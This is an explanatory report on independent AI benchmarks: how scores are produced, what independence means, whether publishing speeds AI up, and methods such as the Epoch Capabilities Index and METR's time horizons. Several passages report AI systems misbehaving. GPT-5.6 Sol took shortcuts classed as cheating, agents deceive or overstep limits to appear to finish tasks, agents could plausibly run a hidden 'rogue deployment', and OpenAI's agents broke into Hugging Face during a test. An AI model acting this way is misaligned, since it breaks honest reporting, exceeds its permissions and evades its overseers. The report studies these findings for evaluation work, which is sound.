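# Independent benchmarks for tracking AI capabilities, and what they need from AI developers

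## What is an independent benchmark, and how is a score produced?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers give the same tasks to several AI systems to compare them, or to each new generation of systems to track progress. About five years ago, for example, researchers at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, tested a model on grade-school word problems. Mint reports in *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* that the model scored 55%, slightly below the 60% scored by a group of children aged nine to twelve, and that the researchers were elated. By 2023 OpenAI's best model passed the same test easily. After that, the test could hardly distinguish a good model from a better one. Researchers call this saturation, and they usually respond by writing harder questions.

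An independent benchmark is designed or run by someone other than the model's developer, the company that trains the model (such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google). Developers also test their own models and publish the scores at launch, so one model can have two quite different scores on the same benchmark, both obtained honestly.

### The main organisations

In *Making sense of AI*, the research nonprofit Epoch AI traces its start to 2021, when volunteers began collecting data on machine-learning models. It now keeps a public hub of benchmark results, some from its own runs and some from outside leaderboards. It also created FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

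METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests AI agents, which are models that carry out many steps on a computer by themselves. It says its purpose is to find out whether developers are on track to lose control of such agents. Beth Barnes, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, formed it in 2022, according to Business Standard. Its best-known measure is a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR measures a task's length by how long skilled people take to do it.

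François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded the ARC Prize Foundation, also a nonprofit, in April 2024. Its *Official Testing Policy* covers three generations of ARC-AGI puzzles, which the foundation gives to both people and models. In the first two generations, test-takers see a task and return a grid, while in ARC-AGI-3 they play a small game, one action at a time.

On his weblog, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes Artificial Analysis as an independent benchmarking and analysis firm. Its Intelligence Index gives each model a single score. In the current version, that score is a weighted average of nine tests in office work, coding, science and general knowledge, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company replaces tests that have become too easy for models. For example, *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article from DeepLearning.AI,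 describes an earlier version that dropped saturated knowledge tests in favour of harder business tasks.

The UK's AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside a government department, with £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. It tests leading models before and after their release. It also provides Inspect, a free software package for running evaluations, which Epoch AI uses for its runs.

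Unlike the other organizations, the Forecasting Research Institute works on predictions and the methods for making them. According to a copy of its site on Longterm Wiki, the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel collects monthly forecasts from computer scientists, economists and others about indicators of AI progress. These indicators include benchmarks that other people built.

### One FrontierMath question from start to finish

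Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes how a score is produced in enough detail to follow one question through the process. The full set has 338 problems, with 295 in Tiers 1 to 3 and 43 exceptionally hard ones in Tier 4. A typical problem would take a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest would take days.

Epoch AI has published twelve of the problems. It has not published the questions or answers for the other 326, which it uses for its headline scores. OpenAI, which funded the work, has exclusive access to a subset of these. Test material that a benchmark's owner withholds is called a held-out set. It guards against contamination, which occurs when a model scores higher because it was trained on the test material or could look it up during the test. Epoch AI warns of possible contamination in MATH Level 5, an older set of competition problems,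 because developers have tuned many models on mathematical content that may overlap with it.

The run begins when Epoch AI's software sends the model a long prompt. Most of it is instructions, with the problem and the type of answer required (such as a whole number or a symbolic expression) at the end. The instructions include advice to make a plan first and check the answer before submitting. The model can reason in writing, up to a limit on the total amount of text, and can write and run Python code using eight mathematical and scientific libraries. The Python tool returns only what the code prints and stops after 30 seconds. It saves nothing between calls, so the model has to redefine any function it wants to use again.

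When the model is ready, it submits a small Python function named answer(), which takes no input and returns the result. If the problem were to count the prime numbers below 100, which is much easier than anything in the set, the function would return 25. The software runs the function and awards 1 point if the result is correct and 0 if it is wrong or missing. The model has to explain its reasoning before it submits, but the explanation isn't scored, so a lucky guess earns the point and a nearly correct argument gets no partial credit.

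The published score is the average of these ones and zeros. Tier 4 has 41 private problems, so each is worth about 2.4 percentage points, and a small gap between two models may be due to a single problem. Each of the 285 private problems in the lower tiers is worth about a third of a point. Scores also vary by chance, because a model can solve a problem on one attempt and miss it on the next. On some of its other tests, Epoch AI accounts for this by running most models 8 or 16 times and showing a margin of error. The ARC Prize Foundation, whose runs can cost up to $10,000, uses a single run.

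Automatic grading is reliable only if the questions and stored answers are correct. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 135 FrontierMath problems and removed another 12, together 42% of the original set. Where the error was in the stored answer, a model that solved the problem correctly had been getting 0 for it.

### What surrounds the question

The prompt, tools, memory and limits make up the harness, the software around a model during a test. Harnesses differ even within one organisation. For a companion set of unsolved problems, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) lists a command line and web search alongside Python, with four attempts at each problem. The ARC Prize Foundation leaves web search off, because a model that searched for help with an unpublished puzzle could leak it onto the web.

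Small details of the harness can affect a score more than the model's ability does. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% over 16 runs by Epoch AI, although blind guessing would earn 25%. The model scored so low because it kept writing its answers in the wrong format, and the scoring program gave those answers no credit.

Elicitation means drawing out the best performance a model can give by finding a suitable prompt, adding tools, or allowing more attempts. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, an essay from the early days of that benchmark, reports that OpenAI's o3-mini, on its high setting, reached 20% with eight tries at each problem and 32% with a Python tool. Each figure measures what o3-mini can do with a particular set of aids, rather than a single fixed ability.

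Many tasks have no answer that a program can check. For AA-Briefcase, a test of multi-week office projects, Artificial Analysis has other AI models grade the finished files. It uses graders from three companies to reduce the bias a model may have towards work from its own family. METR sometimes uses human graders. Its November 2026 update included a task in which models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

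The scoring rule can matter as much as the grader. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model often took shortcuts that METR classed as cheating. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* puts the time horizon at 11.3 hours if those attempts count as failures and at more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR does not consider its test reliable at the longer time horizon.

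### Three routes to a published score

A score may come from the developer or from an outsider who tests the model before or after release. Who ran the test, and when, greatly affects what a reader can check.

Developers usually publish their own scores when they launch a model. For GPT-6.2 Astra, in November 2026, OpenAI published graphs covering nine benchmarks, one of them internal. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz remarks that companies always select such graphs to some degree to flatter the product, and that some of these showed only OpenAI's models. Readers can look up what a public benchmark contains, but they have to take the score on trust unless the developer also publishes its harness and the transcripts.

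For example, a commenter on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* complained that OpenAI reported 32% for o3-mini while Epoch AI reported 11%. Elliot Glazer, then Epoch AI's lead mathematician, wrote that his organisation did not know what OpenAI's higher scores meant. He suggested that OpenAI might have used huge amounts of computing, extra tools or a majority vote over many attempts, and was fairly sure that no member of the public could get such performance from the model. Nobody outside OpenAI could therefore say what the 32% measured, though that does not make the figure false.

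Once a model is on sale, an outsider can test it through the same public interface that customers use. Epoch AI publishes the definitions of its tasks and, for many tests, a log of every exchange with the model and how the software scored each answer. The ARC Prize Foundation publishes its testing code, along with replays of ARC-AGI-3 games. Readers can therefore inspect the set-up and, with some money, repeat the test on the public questions. They cannot do the same for private questions, and Epoch AI's logs for FrontierMath cover only the public ones. The logs also don't show whether a better harness would have produced a higher score. Outsiders cannot test a model this way if the company keeps it to itself, however capable it may be. METR's latest capability results, published in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026),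 were for public models.

Testing before release avoids that last problem. For its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final version of the model and a "railfree" version (presumably one without its usual restrictions). OpenAI also supplied the model's raw chain of thought, which is its unedited working, a guide to OpenAI's own harness, and written answers to a questionnaire. An ordinary customer gets much less than this. The evaluator can learn more, and earlier, but readers can't repeat any of the tests until the model is on sale, and perhaps not even then, since the special versions may never be sold. They do get a report from a second party that has used the model directly.

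Some scores combine these routes. The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3 with the same plain harness for every company, and may also run it with a harness that uses memory features the developer designed. It labels the two results separately, which seems right because the second partly measures the developer's engineering around the model.

### Four kinds of independence

People may call a benchmark independent because of who designed it, who ran it, who paid for it, or who is allowed to publish the result. A benchmark is often independent in some of these ways but not others.

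OpenAI's 32% score for o3-mini came from a test that outsiders designed but the company ran itself. Artificial Analysis also often runs tests it didn't design. For example, one of the nine parts of its index is its own run of AutomationBench, which the software firm Zapier built. So Artificial Analysis runs the index independently of the developers, but other companies with their own products to sell designed several of its parts.

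METR takes no funding from AI companies but uses large amounts of free access to their models. The ARC Prize Foundation accepts donations from AI companies, discloses them, and promises that no donor can influence what it tests or see its unpublished tasks.

The right to publish is the easiest of the four to overlook, because readers see only the results that were published. The ARC Prize Foundation commits to publishing results for an unreleased model within 30 days of the model's public release, and sponsors cannot impose a longer delay. METR had less freedom with GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its post. Companies are not the only ones to restrict publication. In 2024 techUK, a British trade association, reported that the UK's institute would keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation, and would publish only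 selected results.

The clearest case of a body with some kinds of independence and not others is more recent, although it involves a wider assessment, not a benchmark run. METR examined how far AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and that METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the missing parts. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions as a way to avoid helping others go faster. He said METR had "complete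 independence to form their own conclusions", but accepted that the redactions made its work harder for anyone else to check.

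## Why do forecasting and evaluation organisations build benchmarks and publish the results?

The few people who build the newest AI systems hold most of the knowledge about them. In *What is Epoch?* (2025), Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, gives this as a reason for the organisation's work. He writes that, by default, officials, journalists, other industries and outside researchers get only a limited and late view of these systems.

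The case for public benchmarks is that they reveal part of what AI companies know. Forecasters, officials and journalists can then revise their views, and better-informed people make better decisions. Charities call this kind of reasoning a theory of change. Sevilla claims only that more knowledge leads to better decisions on average, and he expects to disagree with some of the decisions that his data informs.

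### How well the chain holds

There is good evidence that AI companies know more than outsiders. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and saw unpublished information about how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls this access unprecedented, which implies that outsiders previously had much less.

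Public tests are informative, but readers often take a score to mean more than it does. Tom Adamczewski, who builds benchmarks at Epoch AI, said on its podcast that he had made this mistake. If someone had told him in 2020 that models would answer questions like those in GPQA, he would have predicted much bigger economic effects than had appeared by the time models got half of them right. His colleague Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team, suggested taking a high score to mean only that the model can do tasks like the ones in the test. GDPval, OpenAI's test of office work, consists of self-contained tasks with all the documents supplied. A model that does well on it can probably write a report that would take a person less than a day, but it is still far from being able to do that person's whole job.

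Forecasters do revise their views, sometimes quickly. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that by the end of the year the best model would have a time horizon of about 24 hours on software tasks. She thought 15 hours was a fairly low outcome and 40 a fairly high one. The best model measured at the time had a time horizon of about five hours. In February METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's at about 12 hours, and Cotra raised her guess for the end of the year to more than 100 hours in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. She raised it despite METR's margin of error of 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because the model had solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks at least some of the time.

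After one new measurement, Cotra roughly quadrupled her forecast of the measure itself, but she didn't change her forecast for a more important outcome. She still put the chance that AI would do all AI research by the end of the year, with no humans needed, at 10%. Other forecasters had told her this was a bit high, and the new result made her more comfortable with it.

The evidence about officials is thinner. In a statement on the US government's AI Action Plan, ARC Prize (2025) claims that the plan includes all three of its recommendations: a varied set of independent evaluators, a federal hub for benchmarking, and American leadership on global AI standards. This is the foundation's own account, and it concerns government support for testing. It isn't evidence that any official has changed their mind about AI because of a score.

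There is a reasonable argument that scores could matter to officials in future. In an online discussion titled *Could someone who thinks capabilities benchmarks are safety work explain the basic idea to me?*, one commenter argued that many policymakers doubt AI will be a big deal, but would want much more regulation if they thought otherwise. These doubters can accept a rule now if it takes effect only when models reach a certain score. Another commenter proposed asking politicians which result would change their minds. The reply was that politicians aren't very good at predicting this about themselves. That seems right, so it is hard to check in advance whether a score would change their minds.

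Companies have already written something similar into their safety policies. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) quotes one of Anthropic's thresholds, which applies if AI capabilities improve at double the expected rate and automated research is a plausible cause. Outsiders who track capabilities can check part of a company's claim about whether such a threshold has been met. They can also dispute the company's reasoning, as METR (2026) did in May when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risks of automated research. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion and objected to, among other things, the sample size and framing of a survey on model use.

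For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks at work or had decided not to. Academics generally thought that public benchmarks captured research progress well enough, but people in product and policy jobs often found them inadequate for substantive decisions. A low score could stop a company from deploying a model, but a high score did not guarantee deployment. The sample is small and dates from September 2024, but it suggests that benchmarks mostly help people rule models out.

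None of this shows that benchmarks lead to better decisions, and that part of the theory of change rests mostly on hope. One awkward case is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) says that cybersecurity benchmarks were arguably giving cause for alarm even before the break-in. If so, the public warning did not prevent it.

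### What Epoch AI wants to find out

Epoch AI chooses benchmarks mainly by whether they will improve the public's understanding of where AI is heading. It chose FrontierMath because hard mathematics would help show whether models can solve new and difficult reasoning problems. Sevilla considers the choice a success because FrontierMath became a popular measure. Popularity is weaker evidence of success than he suggests, because a popular benchmark can still mislead people, as GPQA did.

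At least one funder has supported a benchmark for the same reasons. Soon after FrontierMath appeared, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, recommended a grant for the pilot of another Epoch AI benchmark through Manifund, a charitable funding platform that lets chosen individuals direct its money. The aim was to track and predict progress towards AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what a skilled person can). Aschenbrenner argued that credible forecasts of AGI, and especially of automated AI research, would inform policymakers and set off "important policy efforts". He cautioned that the pilot might fail, and noted that none of Epoch AI's other funding was for this project, which needed money for model use and for people to label data.

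Manifund's Austin Chen approved the grant. He noted that the public write-up was sparser than he would have liked because Epoch AI feared someone would copy the idea. He also noted that Manifund defers considerably to its recommenders, and he would have been happy to give Epoch AI money with no conditions. The grant is therefore good evidence of what funders believe about benchmarks, but nobody involved had to show that an earlier benchmark had changed a policy.

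In August 2026 Epoch AI set out nine questions behind its current work. Three are mainly economic: whether AI can do a whole job, whether it is advancing in areas where large economic effects are likely, and how far the leading models are ahead of the rest. Another three concern where ability comes from: why scores on very different tests rise together, how much a model gains from thinking for longer, and how well training on one kind of task carries over to others. The remaining three deserve closer attention because, for each, we can say what result should change a forecast.

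Epoch AI wants a broad set of tests that would give early notice if AI becomes able to do AI research. Better models could then help build still better ones, which in some scenarios leads to runaway growth in capabilities. Some of these tests already exist. According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), METR's RE-Bench compares agents with human experts on the engineering side of machine-learning research, and OpenAI's PaperBench tests whether agents can reproduce published papers from scratch.

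In episode 47 of the podcast AXRP (2026), METR's David Rein said he would be a lot more concerned at a time horizon of roughly 40 hours, or one week of work, because people might then be able to hand weeks of work to AI systems. He held this view less firmly after a METR trial found that AI tools slowed open-source programmers by about 20% on average, and that the programmers badly misjudged the effect. METR's tests were also nearly saturated by the time a model reached 12 hours, so the set in use in early 2026 could hardly have shown a model crossing 40.

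The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, raised a deeper problem. If research takes five skills, a model with four of them still needs people throughout the work, while a model with all five may not, yet their average scores could be similar. Rein thought this was a fair concern. He hoped that a varied set of tasks would cover most of what matters, but METR had not tested whether its results held for a set of tasks that differed systematically.

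Forecasters should therefore change their forecasts only a little after another high score in programming, but a lot after a good score on the models' weakest skill. That skill may be research judgement, given how badly models did in November at designing evaluations for METR. If METR's researchers began to find such designs worth running, that would be a strong reason to expect automated research sooner. A sustained break in the overall capabilities trend would be another, though it would appear only after the acceleration had begun. Epoch AI adds that the most important research happens out of view inside the companies, and that a realistic test may need more computing than a benchmark's budget can cover.

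**Can AI learn while it is being used?** Epoch AI's EBR-bench has a model play a long, campaign-style board game repeatedly. The model can keep notes from earlier games, but nobody retrains it. As of August 2026, models were not bad at the game to begin with and showed little or no improvement with practice. Forecasters should therefore look for scores that rise from one game to the next, whatever the starting score. If scores did rise, a test before release would no longer set an upper limit on what a model could do, since the model might pick up a dangerous skill after a few weeks in use. Because one board game is limited evidence, a forecaster would want to see the same rise in other settings before revising a forecast much.

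**Can AI come up with new ideas?** FrontierMath: Open Problems is a collection of unsolved mathematical problems, which Epoch AI selects for a reasonable chance of needing what people would recognise as a new idea. A program can check whether each answer is correct, but not whether the method was original. A model might solve a problem by combining known techniques that no mathematician had bothered to try. Epoch AI therefore claims only that any solution is worth looking into. Its impression in August was that mathematicians regarded AI's insights so far as the sort people regularly come up with. A forecast would change if a model produced a solution that specialists in the field called surprising, and ideally more than one. Even then, ideas outside mathematics often need physical experiments, which could delay their effects for years.

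### METR's warnings and ARC Prize's targets

METR and the ARC Prize Foundation test the same models and publish the results for nearly opposite reasons. METR fears that a loss of control could happen too fast for people to respond once the danger is obvious, so it wants to provide "evidence-backed early warnings". Such warnings can go out of date quickly. For example, METR explains in a footnote on its website that it removed finding new security flaws from a list of things that AI would probably do at some point, because AI can now do it.

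Capability scores are only one part of a warning about AI risk. METR's Frontier Risk Report combined results from six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges with evidence about how agents behave and how well companies monitor them. One benchmark, MirrorCode, which METR built with Epoch AI, asks an agent to recreate a complex program without seeing its source code. Agents completed tasks that would take a person weeks. METR concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It did not think they could hide a large one from an active investigation. Benchmark scores alone could not support either conclusion, because both also depend on what the agents would try to do and who would be monitoring them.

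ARC Prize builds its benchmarks around what AI still lacks. In the heading of its 2025 statement, it declares that AGI remains unsolved and that new ideas are needed. Its puzzles are meant to be easy for people and hard for models, and ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently a player picks up skills in an unfamiliar game. The foundation wants benchmarks to "spotlight technological challenges and focus AI researcher efforts toward solving them", so an ARC-AGI result serves its purpose if it leads a company to assign a team to the weakness. For METR, the same reaction would be a side effect, and possibly a harmful one.

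### Does a good benchmark speed up what it measures?

ARC Prize hopes its benchmarks will speed up AI progress, but many other people object to benchmarks for that reason. Developers can use a benchmark to find where their models are weak and check whether a fix has worked, so anyone who thinks AI is already moving too fast has reason to want fewer people building good benchmarks.

The objection has some historical support. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) recounts that an American standards agency spent more than $6.5 million in the 1990s on a face-recognition challenge, to draw researchers to a subject that interested the Department of Defense. In the 1960s, chess led the field to concentrate on search methods that happened to suit chess. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) finds that the choice of tasks in a set of tests substantially affects which method ranks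 first. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) likewise concludes that benchmarks steer progress as well as measure it. But this is mainly evidence that benchmarks affect the direction of research, and a benchmark could change what researchers work on without speeding up the field as a whole.

*Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* (2026) makes the argument about speed most strongly. Its author wrote one of the tasks in METR's own test set and is now less proud of it. The essay asks whose decisions METR's time-horizon chart has informed, and one answer is investors. In January 2026 two partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia cited the chart and wrote that, if there was one exponential curve to bet on, it was the performance of agents on long tasks. The essay also discusses the common comparison with Moore's law, the observation that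 computer chips improve at a steady rate. Gordon Moore, who ran a chip company, said in 2000 that his law had become "kind of a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every firm invested enough to keep up with the curve. The author fears that METR's chart works the same way and thinks, though unsure, that on balance it increases the danger from AI.

A commenter on *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* replied that METR published the chart in March 2025, so it can't have influenced the earlier models whose progress it recorded. This is a good point against the comparison with Moore's law, since the curve was already rising before anyone could use it as a target, but it doesn't show whether the chart has influenced models released since.

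Paul Christiano, who had encouraged the founding of the team that became METR, made the fullest case for publishing in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). He accepted that publication would speed up AI somewhat, but his "wild guess" was that the benefits were 5 to 10 times larger than the harm from this acceleration. He reasoned partly that early investment uses up easy improvements that someone would otherwise have found later. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day now would slow it by about half a day later. He also guessed that a day is worth at least twice as much once AI is powerful, because researchers will then have dangerous systems to study and governments will be paying attention. On these numbers, the half day gained later makes up for the day lost now, so a little acceleration does almost no net harm. However, he was sympathetic to estimates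 of the later slowdown anywhere from zero to 0.9 days.

Christiano's other main reason is that published results mostly inform outsiders, since people who work with models every day already know roughly what the models can do. The 2026 essay agrees that outsiders learn something but is much more pessimistic about which of them act on it. Christiano had governments in mind, and thought that extra enthusiasm from investors would add little because so many people were already pushing as hard as they could. The essay describes venture capitalists copying one another. Their main disagreement is factual, and neither has the data to settle it.

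Newer evidence undercuts one of Christiano's supporting arguments. He thought faster progress on agents in particular might do no harm, partly because agents could become about as useful as people before they showed any serious reward hacking (gaining credit through a shortcut instead of doing the task). METR now finds that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceive or overstep their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it.

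A simpler defence is that companies build private tests anyway. Burnham said on Epoch AI's podcast that firms with budgets in the tens of billions of dollars "surely" don't pay close attention to "benchmarks made by little shops like us". He was inferring this from their resources, and it is probably true of most benchmarks. It fits FrontierMath less well, because OpenAI paid outsiders to make it and is unlikely to have done so if it already had something as good.

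Sevilla writes that many of Epoch AI's projects may help to advance AI, that its staff disagree about whether this is good for society, and that the organisation is "decidedly neutral" on the question. It will take on work that speeds AI up or slows it down, provided that the main purpose is public understanding. Former staff have gone in different directions. One co-founder left to start Apollo Research, which works on AI safety, while another left with three colleagues to start Mechanize, which makes data for automating people's jobs. This neutrality may help readers trust Epoch AI's numbers, because it gives the organisation less reason to distort them. But it doesn't answer the objection, because it won't reassure someone who believes that faster AI is dangerous.

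Nobody in this debate has measured how large the effect is. Christiano's ratio is a guess, and Sequoia's article shows that investors cite the chart, but not that they would have invested less without it. *How to game the METR plot* suspects that the chart has influenced significant investments but concedes, "I've not been in any boardrooms."

The best indirect evidence comes from tests that developers probably aren't aiming at. Epoch AI has a set of puzzles from a game it has never named, and models have improved at them even though it seems unlikely that any company trained for that game. Models can make this sort of progress without a public target. On the other hand, Burnham thinks that developers have tuned their models for ARC-AGI to some extent, and that models make only halting progress on his chess puzzles, which developers presumably have less reason to work on. That pattern would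 fit a moderate effect, in which developers put more effort into the kind of task a famous benchmark tests, while most of the general improvement happens regardless. It is weak evidence about the effect on investors, who may be the larger part of the problem.

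## How do benchmark scores become a measure of progress over time?

A single benchmark can track AI progress for only a short time. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest tier of its FrontierMath benchmark, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro later solved 13%, or six problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro solved 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In September 2026, fourteen months after Tier 4 launched, OpenAI published a score of 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra in a launch table that the software company Vellum reproduced.

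Astra's score of 97.6% means it solved 40 of the 41 private problems, compared with 36 for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and 30 for its Opus 5. A far more capable model could solve only one more, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the test as saturated. The early scores are also hard to compare, because 5% was only two or three problems. The scores don't form a clean trend either, because the last one comes from a corrected set of problems. Errors in 40% of the original Tier 4 problems had limited even a perfect model to about 60%. Adjusted for that limit, GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% becomes about 63%, so part of the jump to 97.6% came from correcting the test.

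Benchmarks also can't distinguish between weak models, because a bad model and a terrible one both score near 0%. To track progress over a longer period, Epoch AI statistically combines many benchmarks, while METR measures tasks by how long they take people.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model one number for its capability. Each benchmark gets a number for its difficulty and another for its slope, which is how sharply scores rise as models improve. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula that connects them:

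predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model's predicted score is its capability minus the benchmark's difficulty, multiplied by the slope and put through the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

A nearly saturated test gives little evidence about which model is better. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2. A model with a capability of 155 is 5 points above the difficulty. Multiplying 5 by the slope gives 1, which the logistic function converts to a score of about 73%. For a model at 165, the product is 3 and the score is about 95%. For a model at 175, the product is 5 and the score is about 99%. The first ten-point increase in capability adds 22 percentage points to the score, but the second adds only four. On a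 test with 41 problems, four percentage points is less than two problems, so luck could easily hide the difference.

Slopes vary a lot between benchmarks. ARC-AGI and a test called WeirdML have the same difficulty, 145.4, but a model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. A steep test separates similar models well but saturates quickly. The essay *A benchmark is a sensor* attributes a test's slope to how much its questions vary in difficulty. A test whose questions are all about equally hard is very sensitive over a narrow range, while one whose questions vary widely covers a wide range but has noisy results because it has few questions at each level.

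Epoch AI's software estimates capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best predict all the scores it has. Even if an old model was run only on an easy test and a new one only on a hard test, the two can be compared when other models were run on both, because those models' results show how much harder the second test is. Examiners use the same technique to compare pupils who took different exams. The software also finds a range of plausible values for each model, and Epoch AI publishes the average with a 90% interval.

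Benchmark scores alone don't determine the scale, because adding ten points to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, as would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places every other model relative to those two. It refits all the data with each new result, so a model's ECI can shift slightly even when nobody has retested it.

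Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* listed 59 benchmarks and 264 models in September 2026. The scores come from three kinds of source:

- Epoch AI runs 13 of the benchmarks itself, counting the old and corrected versions of FrontierMath separately.
- Another 32 come from outside leaderboards, including ARC-AGI and METR's time horizons.
- The other 14 use self-reported scores. Most are older tests, such as MMLU and GSM8K, so these scores probably matter most for the early part of the trend.

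Epoch AI acknowledges in its *FAQ* that developers may publish only flattering scores. It relies on its own runs and outside leaderboards to limit this bias, because both report results good or bad. It also uses each model's highest score on a benchmark across different settings, and includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, where scores are most informative.

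The method's biggest assumption is that one number can describe a model. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the Google DeepMind-funded paper behind the index, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) accept that this is false but find it useful. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, their predictions explained about 81% of the variation on average. But Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while some Gemini models did the reverse. The ECI is therefore better for following the whole field than for choosing a model for a particular job.

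### METR's time horizon

Readers can't tell from an ECI of 150 what a model can do. METR wanted a measure that people could understand without knowing the tests, so it introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures time horizons. METR pays skilled people, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can. The length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an estimate. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the length of the task. This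 is the same S-shaped curve as in the ECI, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. The 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those success rates.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that METR's figures for GPT-5 were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. A curve through those two points gives GPT-5 about a one-in-four chance of completing an eight-hour task. These durations don't measure how long the agent itself takes, which is usually several times shorter. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and results on individual tasks vary widely. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

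METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, introduced in January 2026. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model usually completes and longer ones that it usually fails. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the larger set nearly saturated. When a model completes most of the longest tasks, the estimate depends on a few failures, and the model's 50% point may be beyond any task in the set. That is why METR's margin of error for Claude Opus 4.6 was so wide. Measuring in hours gave METR a scale that lasted longer, but METR still had to keep finding harder tasks.

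In April, Lee (2026) suggested in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, added much longer tasks. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

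The doubling time is more trustworthy than the horizons. METR treats its figure for how long each task takes a human as exact, even if only a few people attempted the task or none finished it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with that uncertainty included. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time is more stable because an error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every model's horizon and doesn't change the growth rate. An error that grew with task length would change the trend, for instance if METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this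 without more data from METR.

### How forecasters use the numbers

The simplest forecast extends the past trend. Ho and colleagues did this in 2025 and projected a time horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with a range of 2.6 to 30 weeks. They called this method naive because it leaves out the causes of the trend.

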